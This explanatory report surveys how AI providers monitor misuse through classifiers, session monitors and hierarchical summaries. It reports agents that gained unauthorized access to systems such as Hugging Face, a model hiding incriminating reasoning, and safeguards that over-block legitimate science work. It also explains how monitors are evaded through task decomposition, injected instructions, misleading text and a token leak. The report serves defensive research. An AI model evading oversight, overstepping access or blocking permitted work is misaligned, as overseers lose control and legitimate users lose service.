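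For its strongest models, Anthropic also deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this band a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the threshold then reaches only this band. The margin was much larger for Claude Fable 5 than at any previous launch.

### What happens after a hit

The mildest response is to only record the score. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system this way on live traffic for a month. A provider can also steer the reply with added instructions, warn the customer, or close the account if violations continue, all of which Anthropic does.

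When a classifier blocks a request on Anthropic's API, the customer's software receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" rather than an error message, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response usually names a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the block comes partway through a reply, Anthropic tells customers to discard the part already sent. An attacker has no reason to discard it, so any delay in flagging harmful text matters. During the red-teaming by Sharma and colleagues, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the flag, and one participant used the error to produce what at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

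Anthropic introduced a softer response with Fable 5 in June 2026. Requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user still got an answer, but without Fable's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's own apps fall back automatically and notify the user, while API customers have to turn fallback on. After a conversation falls back, later requests go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so one flagged request can affect the rest of an agent's run.

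DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* reports that, at launch, Fable 5 gave degraded answers to requests about building advanced AI. These requests now have their own refusal category. Degrading answers without telling the user gives an attacker less to learn from, but an honest customer can't appeal a decision they haven't been told about.

Anthropic's billing rules also give some indication of classifier accuracy. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, to make repeated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It charges in the categories where it measures few false positives, which include biology and the extraction of the model's reasoning but not cybersecurity.

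### Over-blocking and vetted access

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this includes correct blocks, so it is an upper bound on disruption, not a false-positive rate. It is also hard to compare with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported, which covers a narrower set of topics and is measured per query rather than per session. If 0.05% of exchanges were refused at random, about 5% of sessions with 100 exchanges would contain at least one refusal.

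AI researchers soon objected to the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays reports that ordinary scientific vocabulary and even one-word greetings triggered the safeguards. These accounts are anecdotal, but Anthropic has confirmed the general problem. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would shut out legitimate users.

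In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with more detailed exceptions and retrained it. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, so most of what the old classifier blocked was material Anthropic was willing to allow. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no figure for recall. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

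Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded on June 12 with export controls that took the model offline for over two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests had shown that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so programmers got more false alarms for a small gain in security. By September, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the classifiers still triggered more often than with Claude Opus 5.

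Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. So an agent that opens a web page about malware while fixing a server could set off a classifier even though its user asked for nothing suspicious.

Providers answer these complaints mainly by vetting users, since the traffic doesn't show who has permission. Anthropic has said it manually vets the users it exempts from certain classifiers, checking organizational legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. It now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists as well as the Cyber Verification Program for security teams. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 among the models whose advanced cyber capabilities are available to vetted security teams.

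Vetting customers works better than slightly changing the threshold, but it works less well for independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. It also makes a vetted customer's API key more valuable to a thief, because the classifiers are looser on that account.

### Harm that no single exchange contains

A classifier gives the same text the same score, regardless of who sends it or what they sent before. Suppose 10,000 people send the same question about how a type of login page handles failed passwords, and one of them is planning to break into an account. The classifier flags either all of them or none, and if it flags them all, its precision on that question is 0.01%. More training would not help because the attacker's text is identical to everyone else's. Brown and colleagues measured a low AUC for Llama Guard 3 on decomposed prompts, which is what one would expect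 from this reasoning.

Splitting up a task doesn't always help the attacker. Sharma and colleagues give a model in which an attacker needs detailed answers for every step of a process and has a 60% chance of getting each one. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. The model applies when the steps are themselves restricted, as many are in making a chemical weapon. If each step looks like ordinary office work or programming, the chance of getting each answer is close to 100%, and so is the chance of getting them all.

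A single-exchange classifier gives each request one score and keeps no record of previous scores, even when the request includes the earlier steps of a session. So if ten exchanges each score just below the threshold, all ten pass.

The most serious attackers may not stand out by their individual requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group behind an espionage campaign got the highest possible risk score, yet it used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. The group stood out for the software it built around Claude, which let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction. Anthropic is developing separate detection signals for this kind of multi-step execution.

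## Monitors that follow an agent session step by step

A session monitor scores an agent's run repeatedly as the run grows, so it can use earlier steps to interpret the latest one. Logging in to a staff portal looks ordinary by itself, but much less so if the agent got the password through a deceptive email ten messages earlier. Pramod and colleagues describe such monitors by three design choices: what input the monitor receives, when it scores, and what it evaluates.

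### Three design choices

A monitor can read the latest message, the whole history so far, or a selection from it. The latest message takes little compute to read but lacks context, while a monitor reading the whole history can miss a few revealing lines. Extract-and-evaluate is a compromise in which one model copies out at least five quotes that bear on how suspicious the agent is, and a second model scores them, seeing only the quotes and the user's opening request. Arike and colleagues (2026) introduced this design in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* and found that monitors often do better when they see less. Other monitors read a summary instead of quotes.

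A monitor can score the session after every message, after only the agent's messages, or once at the end. *StepGuard* (2026), a guard model with 4 billion parameters, can check a proposed tool call before the tool runs, or audit a finished session and identify the unsafe step. To check a call beforehand, an API provider usually has to hold back the reply containing it, because the customer's software can run the tool as soon as the reply arrives. This leaves little time for the check, and *ToolSafe* (2026) argues that guards with complex reasoning and verification stages are too slow to check every call.

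A content-judging monitor assesses the tasks in the conversation taken together, while an action-judging monitor assesses whether the agent's latest step is harmful and treats everything else as context. Suppose an agent opens an email that contains the line "forward the payroll file to this address", ignores the instruction, and carries on sorting the inbox. The two kinds of monitor could reasonably give this session very different scores, because the conversation now contains a malicious instruction but the agent has done nothing wrong.

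### The harm window

At each scoring point, the monitors in the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The first flag comes at the first message *t* whose score reaches the chosen threshold. It counts as well timed if it falls inside the harm window:

*E* ≤ *t* ≤ *X*

Here *E* is the agent's first harmful commitment and *X* is the tool call that accomplishes the goal.

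In their phishing example, *E* is message 25, where the agent announces that it will send the deceptive email to a company's employees. The draft at message 14 doesn't count because an unsent draft has harmed nobody. The emails go out at message 32, and the agent logs in as an employee at message 51. *X* is message 68, where the agent sends the company's financial data to the attacker. This window is unusually long, as the median for decomposed tasks is ten messages.

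The window extends late enough that a first flag at message 67 would earn full credit, although by then the agent has stolen passwords and broken into an account. To protect the employees, a provider would need to act by message 32.

### What the benchmark contains

The decomposed tasks come from DecomposedHarm, a dataset published with *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The dataset splits each harmful goal into three to thirteen requests and includes ordinary multi-step tasks for comparison. Since it contains only the user's side, Pramod and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to write the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' results. This produced 582 harmful and 583 harmless sessions, plus a harder version of each harmful session with unrelated requests mixed in.

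The benchmark also covers injected instructions, which an outsider plants in something the agent reads. The researchers took recorded runs from AgentDojo, an existing test of such attacks, cut them off around the point where the agent had read the injected instruction, and had Gemma write 2,828 continuations. The agent obeys the instruction in two-thirds of them and ignores it in the rest. Another 1,644 sessions, in which the agent refuses a harmful request, bring the whole benchmark to about 6,200 sessions.

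Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 used prompted general models and three were based on guard models. The table shows four of the prompted configurations, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. All figures except AUC were measured with at most 10% of harmless sessions flagged.

| Monitor | Decomposed: AUC | Decomposed: recall | Decomposed: first flag in window | Injected: AUC | Injected: recall | Injected: first flag in window |
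|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message, judges action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Full history, judges content | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | none within the limit | none within the limit |
| Full history, judges action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Reading the full history helps monitors detect decomposed tasks. The content-judging monitor with the full history had a higher AUC than the single-message monitor on all nine models tested with both. Mixing in unrelated requests lowered recall by only one to five percentage points.

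However, 78% recall is surprisingly high for a monitor that reads one message at a time, since no single request is supposed to accomplish the goal. The phishing example suggests that this is because splitting the task hides the final goal but still leaves steps that are harmful in themselves, such as logging in with a stolen password. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of only 0.60 on the split questions that Brown and colleagues used to test it. Abuse that consists entirely of ordinary steps, such as a series of job applications under a false name, is probably much harder to detect than the table suggests.

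### Why most flags come early

With a threshold fixed in advance, the content-judging monitor flagged 89% of the harmful decomposed sessions before the window opened, 4% during it and 1% after it closed. It missed the remaining 6%.

Part of this difference arises because the content-judging monitor also scores the user's messages, and a flag on the request just before the window opens counts as outside it. When Pramod and colleagues used only the scores on the agent's messages, the share of flags inside the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, almost the same as the action-judging monitor's.

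The researchers inspected 21 of the other early flags, taken from three monitors. Eighteen fell on preparatory steps, such as drafting the phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, which means the window was labeled as starting too late, and one was the monitor's mistake. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

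Whether an early flag is a failure depends on what the provider does with it. It would be hard to justify cutting off a user who has only looked up a staff portal, but the provider could reasonably watch the session more closely without alerting the user. The same threshold flags at most about one in ten harmless sessions, so a flag is somewhat informative. For after-the-fact review, an early flag on a session that later turns harmful is correct.

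The timing figures in the table are also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold for each monitor that gave the best timing on the test sessions. They then set thresholds from a small sample of harmless sessions, as a provider would have to, and averaged the results over 500 such samples. Extract-and-evaluate put 36% of its first flags in the window, the single-message monitor 33%, the action-judging monitor with the full history 26%, and the content-judging one 3.5%. The single-message monitor, the simplest, timed its flags better than a monitor that read the full history because a threshold low enough for high recall also triggers on the first faint sign of trouble, and a monitor with more context finds faint signs sooner. A provider could use a low threshold to select sessions for closer watching and a higher one to interrupt them.

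The false-positive limit is a bigger problem for deployment. When the researchers lowered it from 10% to 2%, five of the six combinations of attack type and basic Gemma monitor had no threshold that met it. These monitors give the top score to some harmless sessions, so no threshold can separate those from the harmful ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did better in this respect. At its strictest threshold, it flagged 55% of harmful decomposed sessions and no harmless ones. But the reported rates imply that the test included only about 131 harmless sessions, so the true false-positive rate could be around 2%, far too high for a large provider.

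### Judging words and judging actions

The content-judging monitor was barely better than guessing on the part of the benchmark that covers injected instructions. Every session in that part contains a planted command, and in the harmless sessions the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the conversation reacts to the command whether or not the agent follows it. Gemma gave 63% of the harmless sessions the maximum score.

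Asking about the agent's current action instead fixed most of this, raising the AUC to 0.985 for the same model and history. Pramod and colleagues repeated the comparison with a pair of prompts based on DecomposedHarm and found a similar improvement. AUC rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In that pair, the prompt about the current action also included the agent's messages, which the original did not, so the change of question may not account for the whole gain.

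The customer is usually the victim in an injection attack. A provider's monitor that can't distinguish an attempted hijacking from a successful one would flag customers just for receiving a malicious email.

Action-judging lowered Gemma's AUC by only 0.008 on decomposed tasks, so it is the better choice if a provider can run only one monitor. But the content-judging version had the highest AUC of the three basic monitors on these tasks, by a small margin, with every model that ran all three. This makes sense because when every action is ordinary, the evidence lies in what the actions accomplish together. Running both would be better still, if the provider can keep the content-judging monitor from reacting to text that outsiders planted.

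### Requests the agent refuses

To separate harmful requests from harmful actions, Pramod and colleagues copied harmful sessions up to the step where the agent first committed to harm, then replaced that step with a refusal. They counted any flag on these edited copies as a false positive, since the agent did nothing harmful.

Every approach did badly by that standard. On most models, the action-judging monitors flagged 28 to 48% of the refused sessions, always on steps before the refusal. The content-judging monitor flagged 82 to 99% of them on the nine models with a usable threshold. Most of those models gave the refusal itself a score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. When an agent writes that it won't continue because the requests look like fraud, a monitor that looks for malicious intent counts that statement as evidence of it.

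A flag on a request the model refused is a poor basis for interrupting an agent, but a provider enforcing a usage policy might want it. A user whose phishing campaign fails because the model refuses has still attempted one and may try again with different wording. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that the request is grounds for suspicion, but they object that such flags use up review capacity the provider needs for attacks still in progress. A sensible design would record refused attempts separately, as evidence about the account, and not send them to the system that stops sessions.

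### Small monitors and the cost of rereading

DecomposedHarm proposes what it calls a lightweight sequential monitor. After each user request, a small model reads all the requests so far, estimates the probability of harmful intent, and halts the session if that probability crosses a threshold. In a comparison of ten models, small models given worked examples or told to reason step by step outperformed dedicated reasoning models and cost much less.

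Their scoring was lenient, though, because it gave full credit for any flag at or before the request that makes the goal achievable, even a flag on the very first request. When Pramod and colleagues reran the prompts on their own sessions, those with worked examples led Gemma to give the top score to between 10 and 31% of harmless sessions, too many to meet the 10% limit. Step-by-step reasoning made Gemma write 49 to 80 times as much text but raised AUC by at most 0.036. It made Qwen3.6 write 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly lowered AUC.

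The basic claim that small models can do this monitoring held up better. On decomposed tasks, the content-judging monitor had an AUC of 0.941 with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 0.963 with a 27-billion-parameter one. Size mattered more for injected instructions, where the action-judging monitor's AUC fell from 0.984 with the larger model to 0.814 with the smaller one.

A monitor that rereads the whole history at every step becomes expensive in long sessions, however small the model. For *N* messages of *L* tokens each, reading every message once takes *NL* tokens, while rereading the history after each message takes

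*L* × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2

If a monitor rereads the whole session after each message, a session of 200 messages of 500 tokens each requires it to process about 10 million tokens, compared with 100,000 if it reads each message once. A provider can reduce this computation by scoring only the agent's messages or by reusing computation from text the monitor has already processed.

A cascade would also save money, but a single-exchange classifier is a poor first stage here because it does not flag sessions in which every exchange looks harmless. If the provider also ran the session monitor on a random sample of unflagged sessions, it could at least estimate how much the classifier misses.

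### Guard models on tool calls

Guard models also benefit from context. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 reached an AUC of 0.913 and Qwen3Guard reached 0.897 on the main set of decomposed tasks when given the whole session up to each of the agent's messages. Their AUCs fell to 0.803 and 0.634 on injected instructions, because no category in their policies describes an agent obeying an instruction its user never gave.

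*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 general language models with seven specialized guards on more than 1,000 tool-using sessions. The general models were consistently better at recognizing risk. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with skill at handling structured data such as JSON, a format widely used for tool calls, but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. So a provider may learn almost nothing from a guard's record on chat jailbreaks about how well it detects risk in agent sessions.

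Accuracy also held up as sessions grew longer, and even improved in the later stages, where the monitors could judge the agent's actions instead of relying on descriptions of its tools. This is encouraging for detecting multi-step abuse, but only some of TraceSafe's 12 risk categories involve abuse. Others cover malfunctions, such as hallucinations and inconsistent interfaces, and the ability to detect a malformed tool call may not carry over to detecting fraud.

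Pramod and colleagues doubt that reading structured data is the bottleneck. When they showed the guards each message separately instead of merging neighbouring ones, AUC changed by at most 0.019. This is a fairly weak test, because it apparently changed how the messages were grouped but not how the tool calls were written. Newer guards may also do better than the ones they used. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes one, AgentDoG, trained specifically to assess and diagnose full agent sessions.

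### How far synthetic sessions can be trusted

One Gemma model wrote all the replies and simulated tool results for the decomposed tasks. It was given the harmful goal, so its text might contain clues that real sessions lack. Pramod and colleagues tested for this by regenerating 50 harmful sessions without telling the model the goal. The content-judging monitor flagged 40 of the new versions, compared with 42 of the originals. Most of its first flags were on the user's messages, which were the same in both versions. Such clues therefore probably didn't help that monitor much, but the test doesn't rule out a large effect on monitors that judge the agent's messages, where any clues would be.

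The timing labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 marked the first harmful commitment in each decomposed session, and a model from another company marked the same message in 27 of 40 sessions. Most of the mismatches were over whether an action was harmful at all. The harmless sessions are ordinary multi-step tasks, so false-positive rates would probably be higher for security firms.

The people in these sessions also do nothing to avoid detection beyond splitting up the task. In a small follow-up, an AI model reworded flagged sessions while keeping the harmful actions, and at most five of 40 then escaped the monitor. Real abusers can also change the actions. Pramod and colleagues contrast their result with SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent is the adversary and designs its actions to look innocent. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, with a 1% false-positive rate, missed 20 of that benchmark's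 40 attacks in all ten tries. Human abusers who adapt their requests probably fall between these extremes.

Step-by-step monitors can also miss violations when the work is divided among several agents. If a coordinating agent gives each piece of a task to a different helper, a monitor that reads each helper's session separately can't connect the pieces, just as a single-message monitor can't connect the messages in one session. A monitor could find all the pieces in the coordinator's session, but the provider can't read that session if the coordinator runs on the abuser's own computer.

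### Session monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a session monitor that runs on live traffic, including API traffic. It reads the model's reasoning, its actions and the conversation, and it can automatically pause or end a conversation when it detects a severe problem. The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each step, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can therefore happen before the monitor intervenes.

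This monitor looks for misalignment, defined here as an agent acting outside its user's intended instructions, for example by making destructive changes nobody asked for. Customer misuse is a different problem, because an agent that carries out a criminal's plan is following its user's instructions, and this kind of monitor might well let it continue.

OpenAI has a separate real-time system for misuse that checks prompts and outputs, sends higher-risk cyber content for deeper review, and blocks replies that violate its policy. Its threat model for cyberattacks includes users who combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI now gives its monitors more context for high-risk users. This concentrates the more intensive checks where they are most likely to find something, but an abuser whose requests all look ordinary may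 never be classed as high-risk.

OpenAI's best evidence that such safeguards work comes from a retrospective test on a July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the AI-model platform Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. However, an agent breaking into another company's systems is relatively conspicuous, so the result is weak evidence that the guardrails would detect a harmful goal spread over harmless-looking steps.

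The model's visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information.

OpenAI warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate agents that run for a long time. In ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

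Coverage also varies with the interface. OpenAI does not run the misalignment monitor on Astra in its older Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In the newer Responses API, OpenAI still checks requests that use neither persistent reasoning nor a continuous connection. But these requests carry no lasting identifier, so it can't link them into a session or automatically pause the conversation.

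## Summaries of long agent sessions

Hierarchical summarization extends monitoring from a single session to an account's recent history. A language model writes a short summary of each exchange, and a model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on them. Anthropic developed the method for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing.

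Sumers and colleagues give two reasons why classifiers weren't enough for this feature. A classifier reduces an exchange to a number, and a list of numbers doesn't reveal a pattern such as a click farm. Classifiers also look mainly for harms already listed, and nobody yet knew how people would misuse an AI that could operate a computer. Having staff search unflagged traffic for new harms would have been impractical and would have raised privacy concerns.

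### From exchanges to a usage report

The summarizer reads one request and its reply, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens in a fixed structure, covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and metadata such as the languages used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyzes possible harms, and cites representative exchanges so a reviewer can check the originals.

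The instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples of each. The model assigns a tier along with its summary, and the tier determines what a person reads. Anthropic can assign tiers to single exchanges, much as a classifier would, or to a whole usage report.

Suppose an account sends 400 exchanges in a month, averaging 60,000 tokens each. That is 24 million tokens, far more than fit in a model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). Summaries of 300 tokens each would total 120,000 tokens, which fit in one window. Much of the text left out of the summaries is history repeated from one request to the next.

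The saving applies only to the usage report, since the summarizer still has to read all 24 million tokens. A provider could reduce that number by summarizing only the last exchange of each run, but it would then rely on the customer's software to send the full history.

### Click farms and explosive precursors

This method should work best on abuse like click farms, where the evidence is repetition, which summaries preserve well. The summary of one exchange might record that Claude opened a shopping page and clicked an advertisement, which on its own deserves the lowest tier. If 390 of an account's 400 summaries record the same thing, the usage report can identify probable advertising fraud.

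The method can also find harms that nobody listed. Anthropic instructs the summarizer to flag overtly harmful use even if no tier describes it. The system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which its specification did not explicitly cover. At launch, the classifiers for computer use targeted anticipated harms, such as creating social media accounts, so they might well have missed these purchases. But this is a single anecdote, and nobody knows how many unlisted harms the summarizer missed.

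Most of what the system found was milder. Claude regularly refused requests that would have violated the policy. Apart from known red-teamers' work, the worst activity was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to monitor potentially harmful cyber activity, and it said that automated influence operations may also be visible only in aggregate. A separate system, Clio, looks for patterns across many users, but in less depth.

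### How Anthropic checked the summaries

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original exchanges, which came from red-teaming and real use. They rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy (nothing made up) and completeness (nothing important left out). Sumers and colleagues report that 96% were at least "mostly" accurate and 98% at least "mostly" complete, but do not say how many summaries the team checked. At those rates, the account with 400 exchanges would have about 16 summaries with major inaccuracies and eight with major omissions.

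The usage reports were harder to check because they contain more inference. A reviewer first read the report and, if it seemed to show a violation, then read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The team found the reports "highly reliable". It also measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgments but did not publish either figure.

Even the unpublished recall figure may be too high. If a report leaves out the abuse, a reviewer who starts from it has no reason to open the exchanges and would count the violation as harmless use. To measure recall on real abuse, reviewers would have to read a random sample of accounts in full without seeing the summaries. If abuse is rare, that sample would have to be very large.

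### The CUAHarm test

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the method outside Anthropic. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, contains 104 malicious tasks. Half are requests a chatbot might also get, such as writing a fake news story. The other 52 require action on a computer, such as disabling a firewall or changing the revenue figure in a company document. The agent gets one instruction and up to 15 steps on an isolated test machine. A script then checks the result, such as whether the firewall is off. Nine models working through a command line completed between 42% (GPT-5) and 90% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the computer tasks.

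Four older models served as monitors. In the basic setup, the monitor saw the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the user's instruction, and a flag at any step counted as a detection. In a harder setup, it saw only the actions. The table gives the share of malicious tasks that each monitor flagged, averaged over the nine agents. The last column leaves out tasks that the agent refused before acting.

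| Monitor | Chatbot-style requests | Computer tasks | Computer tasks, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 76% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 72% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 81% | 69% |

The monitors' overall average recall on computer tasks is 77%. Tian and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but it covers only malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. They wrote harmless versions of some tasks to study refusals but report no false-positive rate for the monitors. GPT-4o's lead could therefore mean that it judges better or just that it flags more. Still, 77% is low for monitors that could read the malicious instruction itself.

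Hierarchical summarization raised detection by up to 13%. The evidence covers only one agent, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and two monitors, and the gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 13% amounts to five more tasks out of 52 if it is a relative increase, or seven if it is in percentage points.

That gain more likely came from making the monitor consider the run as a whole than from fitting more text into the context window. Most agents used 0.5 to 1.5 million tokens on the whole benchmark, or roughly 9,000 to 26,000 per computer task, even counting the history that the agent reread at every step. Any of these monitors could have read a typical run in full. CUAHarm is therefore weak evidence about whether the method can find patterns in hundreds of exchanges from one account, which is what Anthropic designed it to do.

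The models are also out of date. There appears to be no comparable public test with 2026 models, which presumably write better summaries but also carry out much longer tasks.

### Details that disappear

A summary can only lose information about a session. Suppose that half of a set of sessions are harmful, and let *P* and *Q* be the probability distributions of harmful and harmless transcripts. The best accuracy that any monitor could achieve is

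½ + ½ TV(*P*, *Q*)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of transcript are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Summarizing the transcripts can lower TV or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it.

Real monitors often perform well below this limit, so summaries can still help. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When TV was 0, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, as the formula predicts. But when the monitors had the information they needed, two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in their results on short sessions predicted the drop. A monitor with that weakness might do better with a good summary than with the full transcript.

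The biggest problem in detecting multi-step abuse is that a summarizer that processes each exchange separately can miss details that matter only in light of other exchanges. For example, someone seeking remote jobs under false identities might request a cover letter in one name and, in another exchange, interview answers in a different name. The summaries might record "help with a cover letter" and "interview practice". Both are accurate, and a rater would probably call them complete, but without the names, the usage report describes an ordinary job seeker.

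Losses also add up when evidence is spread across many exchanges. If a case depends on *m* exchanges, and each summary independently keeps its piece of the evidence with probability *q*, all the pieces are kept with probability *q*ᵐ. At *q* = 0.98, that probability is 82% for ten pieces and 55% for thirty. These figures are probably optimistic, since 98% is the share of summaries that looked complete to people judging one exchange at a time. Detecting a click farm is much less vulnerable to this, because losing 2% of 400 clicks still leaves 392. The usage report then condenses the exchange summaries and may drop details they kept.

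An early error can also compound. If a summary wrongly states that the user is testing their own website, the model writing the report may interpret every later click as part of that test. Citations help with some of these errors because a reviewer can open the cited exchange and see that the claim is false. They help much less with omissions, because the report can't cite an exchange if the summary left out what made it important.

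Copying out exact quotes, as extract-and-evaluate does, preserves wording that a summary would lose. The summarizer could also record names, addresses and account numbers in separate fields, although this would make the records more intrusive. A third option is to carry suspicions forward from one step to the next. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) on an agent that spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors given only more history missed the task, and only one that tracked accumulating suspicion caught it.

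### Text that misleads the summarizer

An abuser writes much of the text that the summarizer reads and may include statements meant to influence it. Sumers and colleagues withhold the summarizer's exact instructions to make such attacks harder, but they report no test of how well the summarizer resists them. Web pages and files that the agent opens can also contain misleading text.

Summaries can turn a user's claim into an apparent fact. If a user says that they own a network, the summary may describe "an authorized security test". The model writing the usage report then cannot detect that the only evidence was the user's word. A summarizer that always introduced such claims with "the user states that" would at least show that they were unverified.

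An example from Tian and colleagues suggests that an innocent-sounding account can mislead a monitor even if nobody intended it to. The task was to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down. The monitor flagged the commands as malicious when it saw only those, but when it also saw the agent's reasoning, it concluded that the agent had run a legitimate stress test. Seeing the reasoning still helped on average. In another task, an agent secretly copied image files so that someone could steal them later, and the commands alone looked like a backup.

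### Delay and cost

A usage report covers past exchanges, and it needs enough of them to show a pattern. This delay may be acceptable for a click farm, because a ban after two days still prevents months of fraud. It is much worse for a break-in that takes an afternoon. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) argues that misuse has to be identified in real time, or the attack will succeed.

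Writing summaries while the agent works reduces delay. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes DeAction, a system that looks for actions outside the user's task, not for customer misuse. After each action, a summarizer compares the screen before and after and describes what changed. The monitor judges the next action using these descriptions instead of old screenshots. The summarizer runs in parallel with the agent, so it adds no waiting time.

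This also saves a lot of computation. In a hypothetical session of 100 steps with one 2,000-token screenshot per step, a monitor that rereads all the screenshots so far at every step processes about 10 million tokens. If it instead reads the current screenshot and a 50-token description of each earlier step, it processes about 450,000. The summarizer processes another 400,000 because it looks at two screenshots per step, which brings the total to about 850,000, less than a tenth of the original. A provider could also use the descriptions in a usage report, but it would still need a way to group sessions by user.

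### Coding agents and dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives the year's most detailed account of summaries in use. It describes how the company monitors internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, for signs that the model is acting against the company's interests. For over 90% of employees, a supervisor based on Claude Opus 4.5 checks at least 10% of code edits and commands, and each check covers all the actions in the session so far. The supervisor raises about 10,000 flags a week. A classifier removes common false positives, and a tool based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recursively summarizes the remaining transcripts. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

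In this design, summaries are written after detection, mainly so that one reader can manage the flags. The supervisor had 91% recall on 187 synthetic sessions with subtle attacks, but Anthropic did not include the false-positive filter in that test and gives no accuracy figures for the summaries. If a summary makes a real attack look harmless, the researcher would catch the mistake only if that transcript were among the 20. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its strongest agents.

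Automated reading at this scale can also fail before anyone writes a summary. In July 2026, Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident.

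The role of hierarchical summarization in detecting misuse related to chemical and biological weapons is less clear. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was introducing the method for these weapons and for advanced cyber threats. A year later, Anthropic said it had given offline monitoring for chemical and biological misuse a lower priority because the monitoring wasn't "actionable enough". Offline monitoring covers more than summarization, and Anthropic was discussing it mainly as a way to find jailbreaks, so the company may still use summaries for other purposes.

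The decision is a little surprising, since Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to develop such a weapon, and a usage report could bring those queries together. However, real-time classifiers can already block many of them individually.

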